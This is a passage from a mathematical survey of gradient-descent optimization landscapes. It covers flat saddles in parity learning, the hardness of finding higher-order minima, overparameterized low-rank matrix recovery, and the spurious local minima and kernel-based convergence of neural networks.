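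Seventeen nodes must change when n = 32. If the total change has length 0.1, the product of the 17 individual changes is largest when each is 0.1/√17, or about 0.024, which gives 3.5 × 10⁻²⁸. The other 14 nodes can multiply this by at most about 170, and averaging over all inputs and output entries divides the result by 2^17.5, or about 185,000. The loss can therefore fall from 0.125 by at most 3 × 10⁻³¹ within distance 0.1 of the halfway point. The spacing of double-precision numbers near 0.125 is more than ten trillion times larger.

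The true figure is probably much smaller still. Changing only the 17 nodes also creates unwanted outputs, which raise the loss. Furman and colleagues conjecture that the order is n − 2, so that all n − 1 nodes must change, and have checked this numerically for n = 4 and n = 8. The straight line from the halfway point to the network of XOR gates has this property. A fraction s of the way along it, the loss is

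(1 − sⁿ⁻¹)²/8.

For n = 32, the line is about 7.9 long. Moving 0.1 along it from the start lowers the loss by only 4 × 10⁻⁶⁰, and moving to the midpoint lowers it by about 10⁻¹⁰. Gradient flow that starts on the line stays on it. If it starts at the midpoint, it takes about 150 million units of time to escape the saddle, according to the escape-time calculation for flat saddles.

The path from the same point is much less flat for an easier target. If the label is just the first bit, the signal has to pass through only 5 of the 31 nodes. The loss along the corresponding line is (1 − s⁵)²/8, which has fallen by 0.008 at the midpoint. This fits Furman and colleagues' suggestion that a saddle is harder to escape the more a network has to learn in one step.

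### Whether training meets this saddle

The halfway point shows that the landscape for a hard target can have an extremely flat saddle even without bad minimum-norm minima. Nobody has proved that training from a random start passes near this saddle, so it does not yet give a lower bound on training time.

There is a heuristic reason to expect such a visit. The gradient of the squared loss is linear in the target, so its average over all parities is almost exactly the gradient for a target that is ½ everywhere. By the variance argument, the gradient for a typical hidden parity is very close to this average, so training initially pushes the output towards ½. Furman and colleagues also prove that all minimum-norm points with the same output are rotated copies of one another. A balanced run that reaches an output of ½ everywhere has therefore reached a copy of the halfway point, which is a saddle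 of the same order. But the run could be delayed elsewhere first, and the argument applies to most parities, not necessarily to the parity of all n bits.

It is also unclear how much of the hardness comes from flat saddles. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) applies the variance argument directly to gradients. For fixed weights and a random parity of d bits, the variance of the gradient is at most G²/2ᵈ, where G measures how strongly the model's output depends on its weights. This bound holds at any weights, whether or not a saddle is nearby. The gradient can be large and still contain almost no information about which parity is the target.

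Flat saddles also occur with easy targets. As in deep linear networks, there is a saddle where all parameters are zero, and with n − 1 nodes it is very flat even if the network only has to output a constant. Such a saddle slows training only if the starting distribution puts runs near it.

### Flat saddles that no efficient algorithm can always escape

Gradient descent is a simple method, and one might hope to detect flat saddles with higher derivatives. Anandkumar and Ge (2016), in *Efficient approaches for escaping higher order saddle points in non-convex optimization*, show how far this can go. They call a stationary point x a p-th order local minimum if, for some constant C and all y near x,

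f(y) ≥ f(x) − C‖y − x‖ᵖ⁺¹.

A strict saddle fails this test for p = 2. At the origin, the function x²y + y² passes it for p = 3 but fails for p = 4, because the function equals −x⁴/4 along the curve y = −x²/2.

Anandkumar and Ge give an algorithm that uses third derivatives and converges to third-order local minima if the set of points with loss below the starting loss is bounded. It finds a point that approximately satisfies the third-order conditions in polynomial time. The halfway point for parity satisfies these conditions once n is at least 8, so third derivatives cannot distinguish it from a true local minimum.

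For fourth-order local minima, they prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can always solve it unless P = NP. The proof starts from a polynomial q(x) in which every term has degree four. Deciding whether q is negative anywhere is NP-hard. After scaling q so that its coefficients are small, let

g(x) = q(x) + ‖x‖⁶.

If q is never negative, the origin is the only fourth-order local minimum of g. If q is negative in some direction, g falls as the fourth power of the distance from the origin in that direction, so the origin is not a fourth-order local minimum, and q is negative at every fourth-order local minimum. An algorithm that finds any fourth-order local minimum of g therefore also decides whether q is ever negative, since we can check the sign of q at the point it returns.

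The function g is smooth, has a global minimum inside the unit ball and increases along every ray outside that ball. The difficulty is in finding a way down from the flat saddle at the origin, or establishing that there is none. The function may also have bad local minima, but these do not cause the difficulty, since the algorithm is allowed to return one.

*On the Complexity of Finding a Local Minimizer of a Quadratic Function* (2020) proves that even deciding whether a degree-four polynomial has a local minimum is NP-hard. For a quadratic function of n variables constrained to a bounded polytope, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a point within distance cⁿ of a local minimum, for any constant c, unless P = NP.

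These are worst-case results about whole classes of functions, so they do not imply that the saddle for parity is hard for every algorithm to escape. Anyone who knows that the target is the parity of all n bits can write down the line from the saddle to the XOR network. A learner that does not know which bits the parity depends on can find them from noiseless examples by Gaussian elimination, then set the tables to match.

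## Recovering a low-rank matrix with the right rank and with too large a rank

For parity, the theorem that all minimum-norm local minima are global gave no useful bound on training time. In low-rank matrix recovery, a landscape theorem does lead to such a bound. If the model has a few more parameters than it needs, the loss still has no bad local minima, but the last stage of training becomes much slower.

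### Sensing and completion

A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 5 has a million entries, but it is the product of two factors with only 5,000 numbers each. In matrix sensing, the learner has to find an unknown matrix M of low rank r from m measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries:

yᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, M⟩.

The matrix Aᵢ contains the known weights, and the brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching entries. In matrix completion, each measurement is a single entry of the matrix. Recommendation systems use completion to predict missing ratings from the available ones.

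The usual approach writes the model as UVᵀ, where U and V have k columns each, and minimises

(1/2m) Σᵢ (⟨Aᵢ, UVᵀ⟩ − yᵢ)².

If M is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, one factor is enough and the model is UUᵀ. As the number of random measurements grows, its loss approaches ½‖UUᵀ − M‖², called the fully observed loss. In practice the rank r is usually unknown, so people choose a fairly large search rank k.

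### A landscape theorem with usable constants

Ge, Jin and Zheng (2017), in *No Spurious Local Minima in Nonconvex Low Rank Problems*, assume that the measurements nearly preserve the size of low-rank matrices. In the symmetric case with k = r, the condition is

0.9‖B‖² ≤ (1/m) Σᵢ ⟨Aᵢ, B⟩² ≤ 1.1‖B‖²

for every matrix B of rank at most 2r. This is a restricted isometry property. Independent Gaussian weights satisfy it with high probability once m exceeds a constant times r(d₁ + d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the dimensions of M.

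The proof looks at the curvature in a single direction, towards the nearest solution. Solutions come in rotated copies, because U and UR give the same model for any rotation R. Let Δ be the difference between U and the nearest copy, and let E = ‖UUᵀ − M‖ be the error. For the fully observed loss f, the second derivative along Δ is

‖ΔΔᵀ‖² − 3E² + 4⟨∇f(U), Δ⟩.

The last term is zero at a stationary point, and ‖ΔΔᵀ‖² is at most 2E², so the second derivative is at most −E². Every stationary point is therefore either a solution or a strict saddle.

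If the restricted isometry property holds and the gradient at a point has length at most ε, then the second derivative along Δ is at most −0.5E² + 4ε‖Δ‖. When k = r, E² is at least 0.8σ‖Δ‖², where σ is the smallest nonzero singular value of M. So every such point either has a Hessian eigenvalue of −0.2σ or lower, or lies within 20ε/σ of a solution.

These constants do not shrink exponentially with the dimension, unlike those of the Chebyshev–Rosenbrock loss. Perturbed gradient descent therefore comes within ε of a solution in a number of steps polynomial in the dimension, 1/ε, 1/σ, the largest singular value and the size of the starting point. The fully observed loss has no global Lipschitz constant, but the bound still holds because, as Jin and colleagues show, neither gradient steps nor kicks make U grow far beyond the larger of its starting size and the solution's size.

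Xiong, Ding and Du (2023), in *How Over-Parameterization Slows Down Gradient Descent in Matrix Sensing*, note that an argument based only on the loss landscape requires random perturbations to gradient descent, because Du and colleagues constructed examples in which gradient descent without them is exponentially slow.

### Completion from a sample of entries

Matrix completion lacks the restricted isometry property, because a matrix whose only nonzero entry is missing from the sample has the same sampled entries as the zero matrix. The theorems therefore assume that M is incoherent, meaning that no row of its factors is much longer than the average row. The loss in these theorems also includes a penalty for long rows of U.

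Under these assumptions, Ge, Lee and Ma (2016) proved in *Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum* that, in the symmetric case, every local minimum is a solution. Their proof requires each entry of a d × d matrix to appear in the sample with probability at least 1/d times a polynomial in r, log d and two constants that describe M.

Their argument is short for a rank-one target M = zzᵀ with ‖z‖ = 1. Suppose first that all entries are available and the model is xxᵀ. The gradient is proportional to (zzᵀ − xxᵀ)x, and at a local minimum three things hold:

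- the dot product of the gradient with x is zero, so (x·z)² = ‖x‖⁴;
- the curvature in the direction z is not negative, so ‖x‖² + 2(x·z)² ≥ 1, which requires ‖x‖² ≥ 1/3;
- the dot product of the gradient with z is zero, so (x·z)(1 − ‖x‖²) = 0.

The first two imply that x·z is not zero. By the third, ‖x‖ = 1, so x = ±z. Each step uses only sums over the entries of a matrix, and a large random sample of entries gives nearly the same sums. The more obvious proof, which uses the eigenvectors of M, does not extend so easily to the case where only a sample of entries is known.

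Ge, Lee and Ma deduce that stochastic gradient descent solves the problem in polynomial time from any starting point. They also show that plain gradient descent from a random starting point converges with probability one, but they do not bound the number of steps.

Ge, Jin and Zheng extended the result to asymmetric matrices. They added a balancing term, ⅛‖UᵀU − VᵀV‖², to the loss for both sensing and completion. This term limits how far the factors can be rescaled against each other without changing their product.

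### A direction whose target is zero

With k = r, gradient descent that starts near a solution converges at a linear rate. It needs about κ·log(1/ε) steps, where κ is the ratio of the largest singular value of M to σ. With k > r, this rate is lost, and a loss with one parameter shows why:

f(u) = (u² − θ)²/4, with θ ≥ 0.

Under gradient flow, du/dt = −u(u² − θ), so the square s = u² obeys ds/dt = 2s(θ − s). If θ is positive, s approaches θ like exp(−2θt) and the loss falls like exp(−4θt). If θ = 0, then 1/s grows at the constant rate 2, so

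u² = 1/(2t + 1/u₀²) and f = u⁴/4 ≈ 1/(16t²).

From u₀ = ½, the loss for θ = 1 reaches 10⁻¹⁰ at about t = 6 and 10⁻²⁰ at about t = 12. For θ = 0, it reaches the same values at t = 25,000 and t = 2.5 billion.

Gradient descent is slow when θ = 0, even though the landscape is simpler. The loss is then u⁴/4, which is convex and has no stationary point other than its minimum, whereas for θ > 0 the loss also has a stationary point at 0 with negative curvature. The speeds differ because of the PL inequality. Here ½f′² = 2u²f, and near a minimum the factor 2u² approaches 2θ, which is positive when θ > 0 but zero when θ = 0.

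When θ is small and positive, the loss from a start of ordinary size falls like 1/(16t²) until about t = 1/θ, and exponentially after that. *Preconditioned Gradient Descent for Over-Parameterized Nonconvex Matrix Factorization* (Zhang, Fattahi and Zhang, 2025; first version 2021) therefore treats excess rank as the limit of ill-conditioning in which κ is infinite.

To see where zero targets come from, take the loss ¼‖UUᵀ − M‖² with M and U both diagonal. The loss is then a sum of scalar losses, one for each column of U. The target θ is a nonzero eigenvalue of M for r of the columns and zero for the k − r extra columns.

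For general U and diagonal M, some rows of U must shrink to zero, and gradient flow shrinks them at rates set by the eigenvalues of UᵀU. When k = r, these eigenvalues approach the nonzero eigenvalues of M and stay away from zero. When k > r, k − r of them go to zero together with the rows, so gradient flow slows down as it approaches the solution.

Zhang and colleagues write that gradient descent may reach ten digits of accuracy in a few hundred steps when the rank is exactly right, but may reach only one or two digits after tens of thousands of steps when the rank is too large. This slowdown can occur even if the chosen rank k is too large by just one.

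The landscape theorem still holds when k is larger than the true rank r. If we add k − r columns of zeros to the solution, the calculation of Ge, Jin and Zheng still gives negative curvature at every stationary point with E > 0. But the bound E² ≥ 0.8σ‖Δ‖² fails, because the smallest singular value of the padded solution is zero.

The same calculation does give a weaker guarantee that, up to factors that depend on k, every point has a gradient of length at least E^(3/2) or a Hessian eigenvalue of −E or lower. Perturbed gradient descent can therefore still reach a given accuracy in polynomial time. The guarantee does not imply a linear rate, which would need a gradient of order E near the solution. The scalar loss u⁴/4 shows that the power 3/2 is right, because its slope is u³ where the error in u² is E = u².

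### Random starts with one factor

The scalar calculation assumes a diagonal start. Xiong and colleagues prove that gradient descent is also slow from ordinary random starts. They analyse gradient descent on the fully observed symmetric loss, starting from Gaussian entries of small scale α. After an initial phase, with high probability, the squared error E² is at least a constant times (α²/t)², where t is the number of steps and the constant depends on the dimension, the step size and M. Combining earlier results gives an upper bound on E² of order 1/t².

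The proof tracks the total squared length of the rows that should be zero. If this total is A, one step can lower it by at most order ηA², as in the scalar case. The theorem requires k to be at least of order (rκ)⁸, with logarithmic factors, so it does not cover a search rank only one above the true rank.

The factor α⁴ in the lower bound matters in practice. In the scalar loss with θ = 0, u² stays close to its starting value α² until t is about 1/(2α²). For α = 0.01, an unneeded direction initially contributes only 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ to the loss, which starts to fall noticeably only after about t = 5,000. The needed directions grow from the same small start in a time proportional to log(1/α). If a remaining loss of this size per unneeded direction is acceptable, the run can stop before the slow phase begins.

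### Two factors and the value of imbalance

An asymmetric model UVᵀ can avoid the sublinear rate. For one unneeded direction, the loss is ½(ab)², where a and b are the entries of the two factors. If they start out unbalanced, with a² − b² = c > 0, the loss falls at least as fast as exp(−2ct), as in a linear network with two layers of width one. If a = b at the start, they remain equal and the loss falls only like 1/t².

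Xiong and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges linearly for asymmetric matrix sensing with excess rank. The entries of U start at scale α and those of V at scale α/3, which creates an imbalance of order α². After an initial phase, the bound on the squared error is multiplied by (1 − ηα²/8)^(1/4) at each step. The theorem also applies to symmetric targets, so gradient descent eventually converges to such a target exponentially faster with two separate factors than with one shared factor.

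The advantage takes time to appear if α is small. The theorem requires a step size η of at most order α⁴, so it guarantees a constant-factor improvement only about every 1/α⁶ steps. Some dependence on α is unavoidable. In an example with k = r + 1 and a diagonal start, Xiong and colleagues show that the squared error is at least (α⁴/36)(1 − 4ηα²)²ᵗ after the initial phase.

They also propose a remedy that changes a single step. Once the run is close to the solution, they apply a suitable rotation to the two factors and rescale their columns so that all singular values of U equal some β and UVᵀ stays the same. In the scalar case, this replaces a and b with β and ab/β. From then on, b shrinks at a rate of about β², and β can be as large as a constant times σ, whatever α was.

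The balancing term of Ge, Jin and Zheng has the opposite effect. In the scalar case,

½(ab)² + ⅛(a² − b²)² = ⅛(a² + b²)².

Under gradient flow on this loss, a² + b² falls like 1/t from every starting point, so an initial imbalance no longer speeds up convergence. The term that makes the landscape theorem hold for asymmetric matrices therefore prevents linear convergence when the rank is too large.

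Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Convergence Rates of Factorized Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Asymmetric Matrix Sensing*, analyse this regularised loss with noisy measurements. From a start close enough to the solution, the largest singular value of UVᵀ − M is at most a constant times the larger of

1/(ηt + 1/σ) and κs√((d₁ + d₂)/m),

where s is the noise level. They also give a noise-free 2 × 2 example in which the error does fall like 1/(ηt). At exact rank, they prove that the first term shrinks at a linear rate instead.

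The second term is the error caused by the noise. Once the first term has fallen to this level, more steps do not improve the bound. The slowdown therefore matters most when the measurements are nearly exact and the user wants many correct digits.

### Preconditioning

Another remedy, scaled gradient descent, changes the direction of each step. For the symmetric loss, it multiplies the gradient by the inverse of UᵀU. In the scalar case with θ = 0, this turns the update u − ηu³ into (1 − η)u, so u converges to 0 at a linear rate. The extra computation is small because UᵀU is only k × k.

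At exact rank, the scaling also removes the dependence on κ. The number of steps plain gradient descent needs grows at least in proportion to κ (*Scaled Gradient Descent for Ill-Conditioned Low-Rank Matrix Recovery with Optimal Sampling Complexity*, 2026). In some applications κ is as high as 10¹⁵ (Liu, Han and colleagues, *Efficient Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing from Noisy Measurements via Alternating Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, 2025).

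When the chosen rank is too large, UᵀU becomes nearly singular as the iterates approach the solution, and inverting it makes the steps erratic. Zhang and colleagues therefore add λI to UᵀU before inverting. They keep λ within a constant factor of the current error, because a very large λ makes the method behave like plain gradient descent and a very small one leaves the steps erratic. Without noise, the square root of the loss is a suitable value for λ.

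They prove linear convergence from a start near the solution, at a rate that depends on neither κ nor the excess rank. The PL inequality holds when the gradient's length is measured using UᵀU + λI, though it fails for the ordinary length. The quadratic with μ = 10⁻⁶ was a simple case of this, since a change of units turned it into a round bowl. In a test with a 4 × 4 matrix of rank 2 and k = 4, plain gradient descent slowed to a sublinear rate, scaled gradient descent behaved erratically, and the damped version converged linearly.

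Liu and colleagues avoid having to choose λ by updating the two factors of an asymmetric model in turn. With V fixed, finding the best U is an ordinary least-squares problem. If all entries are available and V has full column rank, the preconditioned step moves U a fraction η of the way to the least-squares solution. They prove that the method converges at a linear rate from random starts of ordinary size, down to an error set by the noise, even when k is too large. In their experiments, it converged faster than the other methods they tried.

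### One neuron learned by several

Extra parameters can cause a similar slowdown in a nonlinear network. In *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, Xu and Du (2023) train a network that sums the outputs of n ReLU neurons to imitate a single neuron max(v·x, 0) on Gaussian inputs. Earlier work had proved that the squared loss falls exponentially when n = 1. For n ≥ 2, Xu and Du prove that gradient descent from a small Gaussian start converges to a global minimum with high probability, and that the loss after t steps is at most of order 1/t³. They prove a lower bound of the same order for gradient flow.

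Training has three phases. The neurons' weight vectors first turn towards v while they are still short. They then grow until their sum is close to v, and the error in their total length along v shrinks exponentially. In the last phase, the remaining differences between their directions disappear slowly.

We can derive the power of t from a symmetric case. Let ‖v‖ = 1, and let two neurons have weights v/2 + z and v/2 − z, with z small and perpendicular to v. Their outputs add up to the correct value unless exactly one neuron is active. This happens with probability of order ‖z‖, and the error is then of order ‖z‖, so the loss is of order ‖z‖³. Its gradient is of order ‖z‖², so ‖z‖ falls like 1/t and the loss like 1/t³.

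With the constants included, the loss is about π²/(6t³) and reaches 10⁻¹⁰ at about t = 2,500. A single neuron's loss eventually falls like exp(−t), so it reaches that value within a few dozen units of time. If several neurons start with exactly the same weights, they stay identical and also converge exponentially, but a random start gives them identical weights with probability zero.

Less is known about the loss landscape when several neurons are trained to match a single neuron. Xu and Du's convergence theorem covers only small random initialisations and allows a small probability of failure, so it does not rule out bad local minima.

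They summarise what earlier papers proved about networks trained to imitate several fixed neurons. There are no bad local minima with two trained and two fixed neurons, but there can be with more than two of each, even when the numbers are equal. Arjevani and Field showed that adding trained neurons eliminates some types of these minima. However, Safran and colleagues found that when the fixed neurons have orthogonal weights and there are more trained neurons than fixed ones, the PL inequality fails even close to a global minimum.

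Adding neurons can improve the loss landscape while slowing convergence. However, very wide networks can still converge at a linear rate on a finite dataset.

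## Networks with bad local minima that gradient descent still trains

The last section showed that extra neurons can remove some bad local minima and still slow convergence. Gradient descent can also succeed on a loss that has bad local minima. On the one-dimensional loss with two wells, it ended in the bad well from only 1% of the starts, but in a small convolutional network it can end in the bad minimum from half of them. Very wide networks have bad minima too, but training from a standard random start almost never gets near one.

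### A convolutional network with a bad minimum

Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Learns One-hidden-layer CNN*, study a network that reads its input, such as an image, in k separate patches of p numbers each. It applies the same filter w, a vector of p weights, to every patch Z₁, …, Zₖ and outputs

a₁·max(w·Z₁, 0) + … + aₖ·max(w·Zₖ, 0).

Training adjusts both the filter w and the output weights a. The targets come from a network of the same form with unknown parameters w* and a*, so the minimum loss is 0. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians, and the loss f is half the squared error, averaged over infinitely many inputs. Doubling w and halving a leaves the output unchanged, so Du and colleagues write the filter as w = v/‖v‖, which has length 1, and train v instead.

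Take ‖w*‖ = 1. Let φ be the angle between w and w*, and let S and S* be the sums of the entries of a and a*. Then

4πf = (π − 1)(‖a‖² + ‖a*‖²) − 2(g(φ) − 1)(a·a*) + (S − S*)²,

where g(φ) = (π − φ)cos φ + sin φ. This function falls from π at φ = 0 to 1 at 90 degrees and 0 at 180 degrees.

The angle appears only in the middle term, so gradient descent lowers the loss by turning the filter w towards w* if a·a* is positive and towards −w* if it is negative.

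Du and colleagues show that a run that converges with a·a* ≠ 0 can end at only two kinds of point. One is the global minimum, with w = w* and a = a*. At the other, w = −w* and a contains the best output weights for this wrong filter. Solving for these weights gives

(π − 1)(a·a*) = −‖a*‖² + πS*²/(k + π − 1).

If the right-hand side is negative, this point is a bad local minimum, because the loss is a convex quadratic in a and turning the filter slightly away from −w* raises the loss. When S* = 0, the loss there is 0.133‖a*‖², not much lower than the 0.170‖a*‖² of a network that always outputs 0.

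Let ρ = S*²/‖a*‖², which lies between 0 and k. The bad minimum exists when ρ is below 1 + (k − 1)/π. If all entries of a* are equal, ρ = k, so there is no bad minimum. If positive and negative entries nearly cancel, ρ is small, so the bad minimum exists.

### Which starts succeed

Gradient descent with a small enough step size reaches the global minimum if, at the start, a·a* > 0, φ is below 90 degrees and |S| ≤ |S*|. The proof shows that a·a* stays positive and φ stays below 90 degrees. Under gradient flow,

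2π·d(a·a*)/dt = −(π − 1)(a·a*) + (g(φ) − 1)‖a*‖² + S*(S* − S).

When the angle is below 90 degrees, g exceeds 1, so the second term is positive. The third term is never negative, because S cannot overshoot S*. So a·a* cannot fall to zero, and the filter keeps turning towards w*.

Du and colleagues choose a random start by drawing v uniformly from the unit sphere and a uniformly from a ball of radius |S*|/√k, which guarantees the condition on S. If |S*| is unknown, they suggest halving the radius after each failure. The signs of v·w* and a·a* are each right with probability ½, so one start meets all the conditions with probability ¼. Exactly one of the four starts (v, a), (v, −a), (−v, a) and (−v, −a) meets them, so running gradient descent from all four is enough. If the starts are drawn independently instead, there is about a 1% chance that none of 16 meets the conditions.

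If ρ is below one over a certain polynomial in p, then with high probability one of the same four starts also leads to the bad minimum. By symmetry, a single random start therefore fails with probability roughly ¼ or more.

Du and colleagues ran 5,000 random starts with p = 6 for each of several values of k and ρ. The table gives the fraction that reached the global minimum and the value of ρ at which the bad minimum disappears according to the formula above.

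| k | Bad minimum exists for ρ below | ρ = 0 | ρ = 4 | ρ = 9 | ρ = 16 | ρ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.6 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 64 | 21.1 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 100 | 32.5 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

When ρ = 0, the ball has radius zero, so a starts at 0. It then moves along a* if φ is below 90 degrees and along −a* otherwise, so gradient descent succeeds with probability 1/2. As ρ increases, the success rate rises to 1, at about the value where the bad minimum disappears.

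### A slow phase and a fast phase

A successful run takes a number of steps polynomial in k and p, most of them in a slow phase at the start. As on the sphere, a random start overlaps little with the target. Cos φ is about 1/√p, and a·a* is also small. The filter turns at a speed proportional to a·a*, and the growth of a·a* depends on g(φ) − 1, which is about 1.6·cos φ near 90 degrees. Each layer therefore improves slowly until the other has improved. Once cos φ and a·a* are no longer small, the error shrinks at a linear rate. In a run with k = 20 and p = 25, the slow phase lasted about 200 steps.

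The slow phase lasts at most on the order of 1/(ηβ·cos φ) + 1/η steps, where η is the step size, β is, up to scaling, the smaller of a·a* and (g(φ) − 1)‖a*‖², and a and φ take their initial values. This bound is probably pessimistic. When S* = 0, the point with φ = 90 degrees and a = 0 is a strict saddle, and gradient flow leaves its neighbourhood in time that grows only as log p.

The analysis assumes Gaussian inputs and averages over infinitely many of them. Du and colleagues say that it extends easily to other rotation-invariant inputs, but that extending it to more general inputs remains a challenge.

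### Bad local minima at any width

Theorists long believed that enough neurons would remove all bad local minima. A classical theorem claimed this for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons and at least as many neurons as training examples. Its proof showed that, after an arbitrarily small change to any point, there is a path to a global minimum along which the loss strictly decreases.

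Sun and colleagues explain why this is not enough, using the loss (1 − v·h(w))² with h(w) = −(w − 1)²/8. At v = w = 1, the output is 0 and the loss is 1. Nearby, v is positive and h is at most 0, so the loss is at least 1 and the point is a bad local minimum. But after a tiny change to w, steadily lowering v to a large negative value reduces the loss to 0. The classical proof established a property that flat local minima like this one satisfy.

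The theorem itself is also false. Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, constructed counterexamples for networks of any depth and width, provided the last hidden layer has at least two neurons. An activation is the nonlinear function each neuron applies, such as ReLU. Christof and Kowalczyk (2022), in *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima*, proved a stronger result for activations that are linear on some interval, such as ReLU. If every hidden layer has at least two neurons, bad local minima exist for every target function that is not affine (linear plus a constant).

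Three examples illustrate the construction for ReLU. Let the inputs be −1, 0 and 1 and the targets 1, 0 and 1. Two neurons can fit these exactly, because |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). Now take any number of neurons, give each an input weight of 0 and a bias of 1, and choose the output weights so that the network outputs ⅔ everywhere. This is the best affine fit, and its loss, half the sum of squared errors, is ⅓. Every neuron is active on all three inputs and stays active after small changes to the weights, so the network still computes an affine function on those inputs. No affine function has a lower loss, so this is a local minimum however many neurons the network has.

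For general data, the harder part is showing that the network can do better than the best affine fit. Christof and Kowalczyk deduce this from the fact that sums of enough neurons can approximate any continuous function (the universal approximation theorem). In a network with one hidden layer, if the affine fit leaves some error, at least one possible neuron must correlate with that error, since otherwise no sum of neurons could approximate it. One ReLU neuron can compute the affine fit on a bounded set of inputs, so a second can reduce the error.

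Bad local minima are more delicate to construct with smooth activations, because small changes to the weights also bend the output. With one-dimensional inputs, the change in output is a combination of a constant, x and x², apart from smaller terms. Ding and colleagues choose labels that make the error uncorrelated with the constant and x, and set the weights so that small changes can add x² only with the sign that raises the loss. This requires at least three examples, and they prove that for a broad class of activations there are no bad local minima with only one or two examples. The labels have to be chosen to suit the inputs, but for a wide layer of sigmoid neurons with one-dimensional inputs and more than five examples, they find bad minima for a set of labels with positive volume.

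These results contradict Golikov's statement that all local minima of sufficiently wide nonlinear networks are global. Some wide networks do have a weaker property, which is that their loss has no bad valleys. This means that from any point, there is a path along which the loss never rises and gets as close to the minimum as desired. The classical example above shows that a loss with this property can still have flat bad minima.

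### The kernel matrix

Ding and colleagues stress that their result does not make wide networks hard to train. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent trains such networks at a linear rate. They take n training inputs xᵢ of length 1 and one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons, whose output for xᵢ is

uᵢ = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ·max(wᵣ·xᵢ, 0).

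The weight vectors wᵣ start as standard Gaussians. Each output weight aᵣ is set to 1 or −1 at random and stays fixed. The loss is f = ½‖u − y‖², where u is the vector of outputs and y is the vector of targets.

The proof follows the n outputs rather than the weights. Under gradient flow the chain rule gives

du/dt = −H(u − y), where Hᵢⱼ = ∇uᵢ·∇uⱼ.

The n × n matrix H is the kernel matrix. Its entry Hᵢⱼ is xᵢ·xⱼ multiplied by the fraction of neurons that are active on both inputs. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of H. Since ∇f is the sum of the gradients ∇uᵢ weighted by the errors uᵢ − yᵢ,

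‖∇f‖² = (u − y)ᵀH(u − y) ≥ λ‖u − y‖² = 2λf.

This is the PL inequality, with λ in place of a fixed constant. Any stationary point where λ is positive has zero loss. The task is to show that λ starts well above zero and stays there.

At the start, with many neurons, H is close to its average over the random weights. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) gives the entries of this average matrix as

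xᵢ·xⱼ·(π − θᵢⱼ)/(2π),

where θᵢⱼ is the angle between the two inputs. Let λ₀ be its smallest eigenvalue. If the inputs are orthogonal, λ₀ = ½. For two inputs 0.1 radians apart, λ₀ is only about 0.018, because the network has to learn to give different outputs for nearly identical inputs. Du and colleagues prove that λ₀ is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel.

### Why the eigenvalue hardly changes

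Suppose that λ stays above λ₀/2. Then f shrinks at least as fast as exp(−λ₀t), and the path that the weights take has finite length. To see this, note that √f falls at the rate ‖∇f‖²/(2√f), which by the inequality above is at least ½√λ₀·‖∇f‖. Integrating over the whole run gives

path length ≤ 2√(f(0)/λ₀).

This bound does not contain the width m. The m neurons share the movement, and each one moves at most

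(2/λ₀)·√(n/m)·‖u(0) − y‖,

which tends to zero as m grows. (The published version lacks the factor 2, which does not affect the order of the result.)

The matrix H depends on the weights only through which neurons are active on which inputs. If a neuron moves by at most R, it can switch on or off for xᵢ only if wᵣ·xᵢ was between −R and R at the start. Since wᵣ·xᵢ is a standard Gaussian, the probability of that is at most 0.8R. Each of the n² entries of H then changes by at most 1.6R on average, so λ falls by at most about 1.6n²R. Therefore λ stays above λ₀/2 if R is at most of order λ₀/n².

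The bound on the movement and the bound on λ each depend on the other, but we can prove both together by considering the first time at which some neuron has moved by R. Until then λ is at least λ₀/2, so no neuron can have moved further than the bound above. If m is large enough to make that bound smaller than R, no neuron ever moves by R. The initial error ‖u(0) − y‖ is of order √n, so the required width is of order n⁶/λ₀⁴, or n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³) with the failure probability δ included. Gradient descent with a step size of order λ₀/n² converges at a linear rate at the same width.

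The bad minima of this network must lie outside the region where training takes place. With a single training example of input length 1 and target 1, any point where every neuron is inactive on the input is a bad local minimum, because the output is 0 and small changes to the weights leave it there. At a random start about half of the neurons are active, and switching them all off requires moving a total distance of about √(m/2), or 71 for m = 10,000. The bound on the length of the training path from a typical start is about 2.4 at any width, so training never reaches these minima.

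### The local PL condition

The same reasoning works for any smooth loss. Suppose that the PL inequality holds with constant μ on the ball of radius r around the starting point x₀, and that

r > √(2f(x₀)/μ).

Gradient flow then stays in the ball, because its path can be no longer than the right-hand side, and it converges to a global minimum at a linear rate. The loss can have any number of bad minima outside the ball. In *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025) credit this local form of the condition to Chatterjee and to Liu, Zhu and Belkin, but find it an unsatisfactory explanation of why networks train well because it restricts the starting point too much.

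For the loss with two wells, the condition covers only half of the starts from which gradient descent succeeds. The PL inequality holds with μ = 1 on the good side of the crossing at 0.99. From a start x₀, the path has length x₀, but the largest ball that avoids the bad well has radius 0.99 − x₀, so the condition covers only starts below 0.495. It misses the others because the ball also extends towards the bad well, although the path leads away from it.

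For two-layer linear networks, *A Local Polyak-Lojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* (2025) replaces the single constant with one that depends on the current weights. It bounds this constant using the initial weights and the current loss, and derives a linear convergence rate without assuming infinite width or infinitely small steps.

### How wide a network has to be

The first width requirements were far beyond practical widths. For 1,000 orthogonal inputs, n⁶/λ₀⁴ is 1.6 × 10¹⁹ neurons, not counting the constant factor and the dependence on δ. Most of this requirement comes from keeping the activity patterns fixed, since a width of order n²/λ₀², up to a logarithm, is already enough for λ to start above ¾λ₀.

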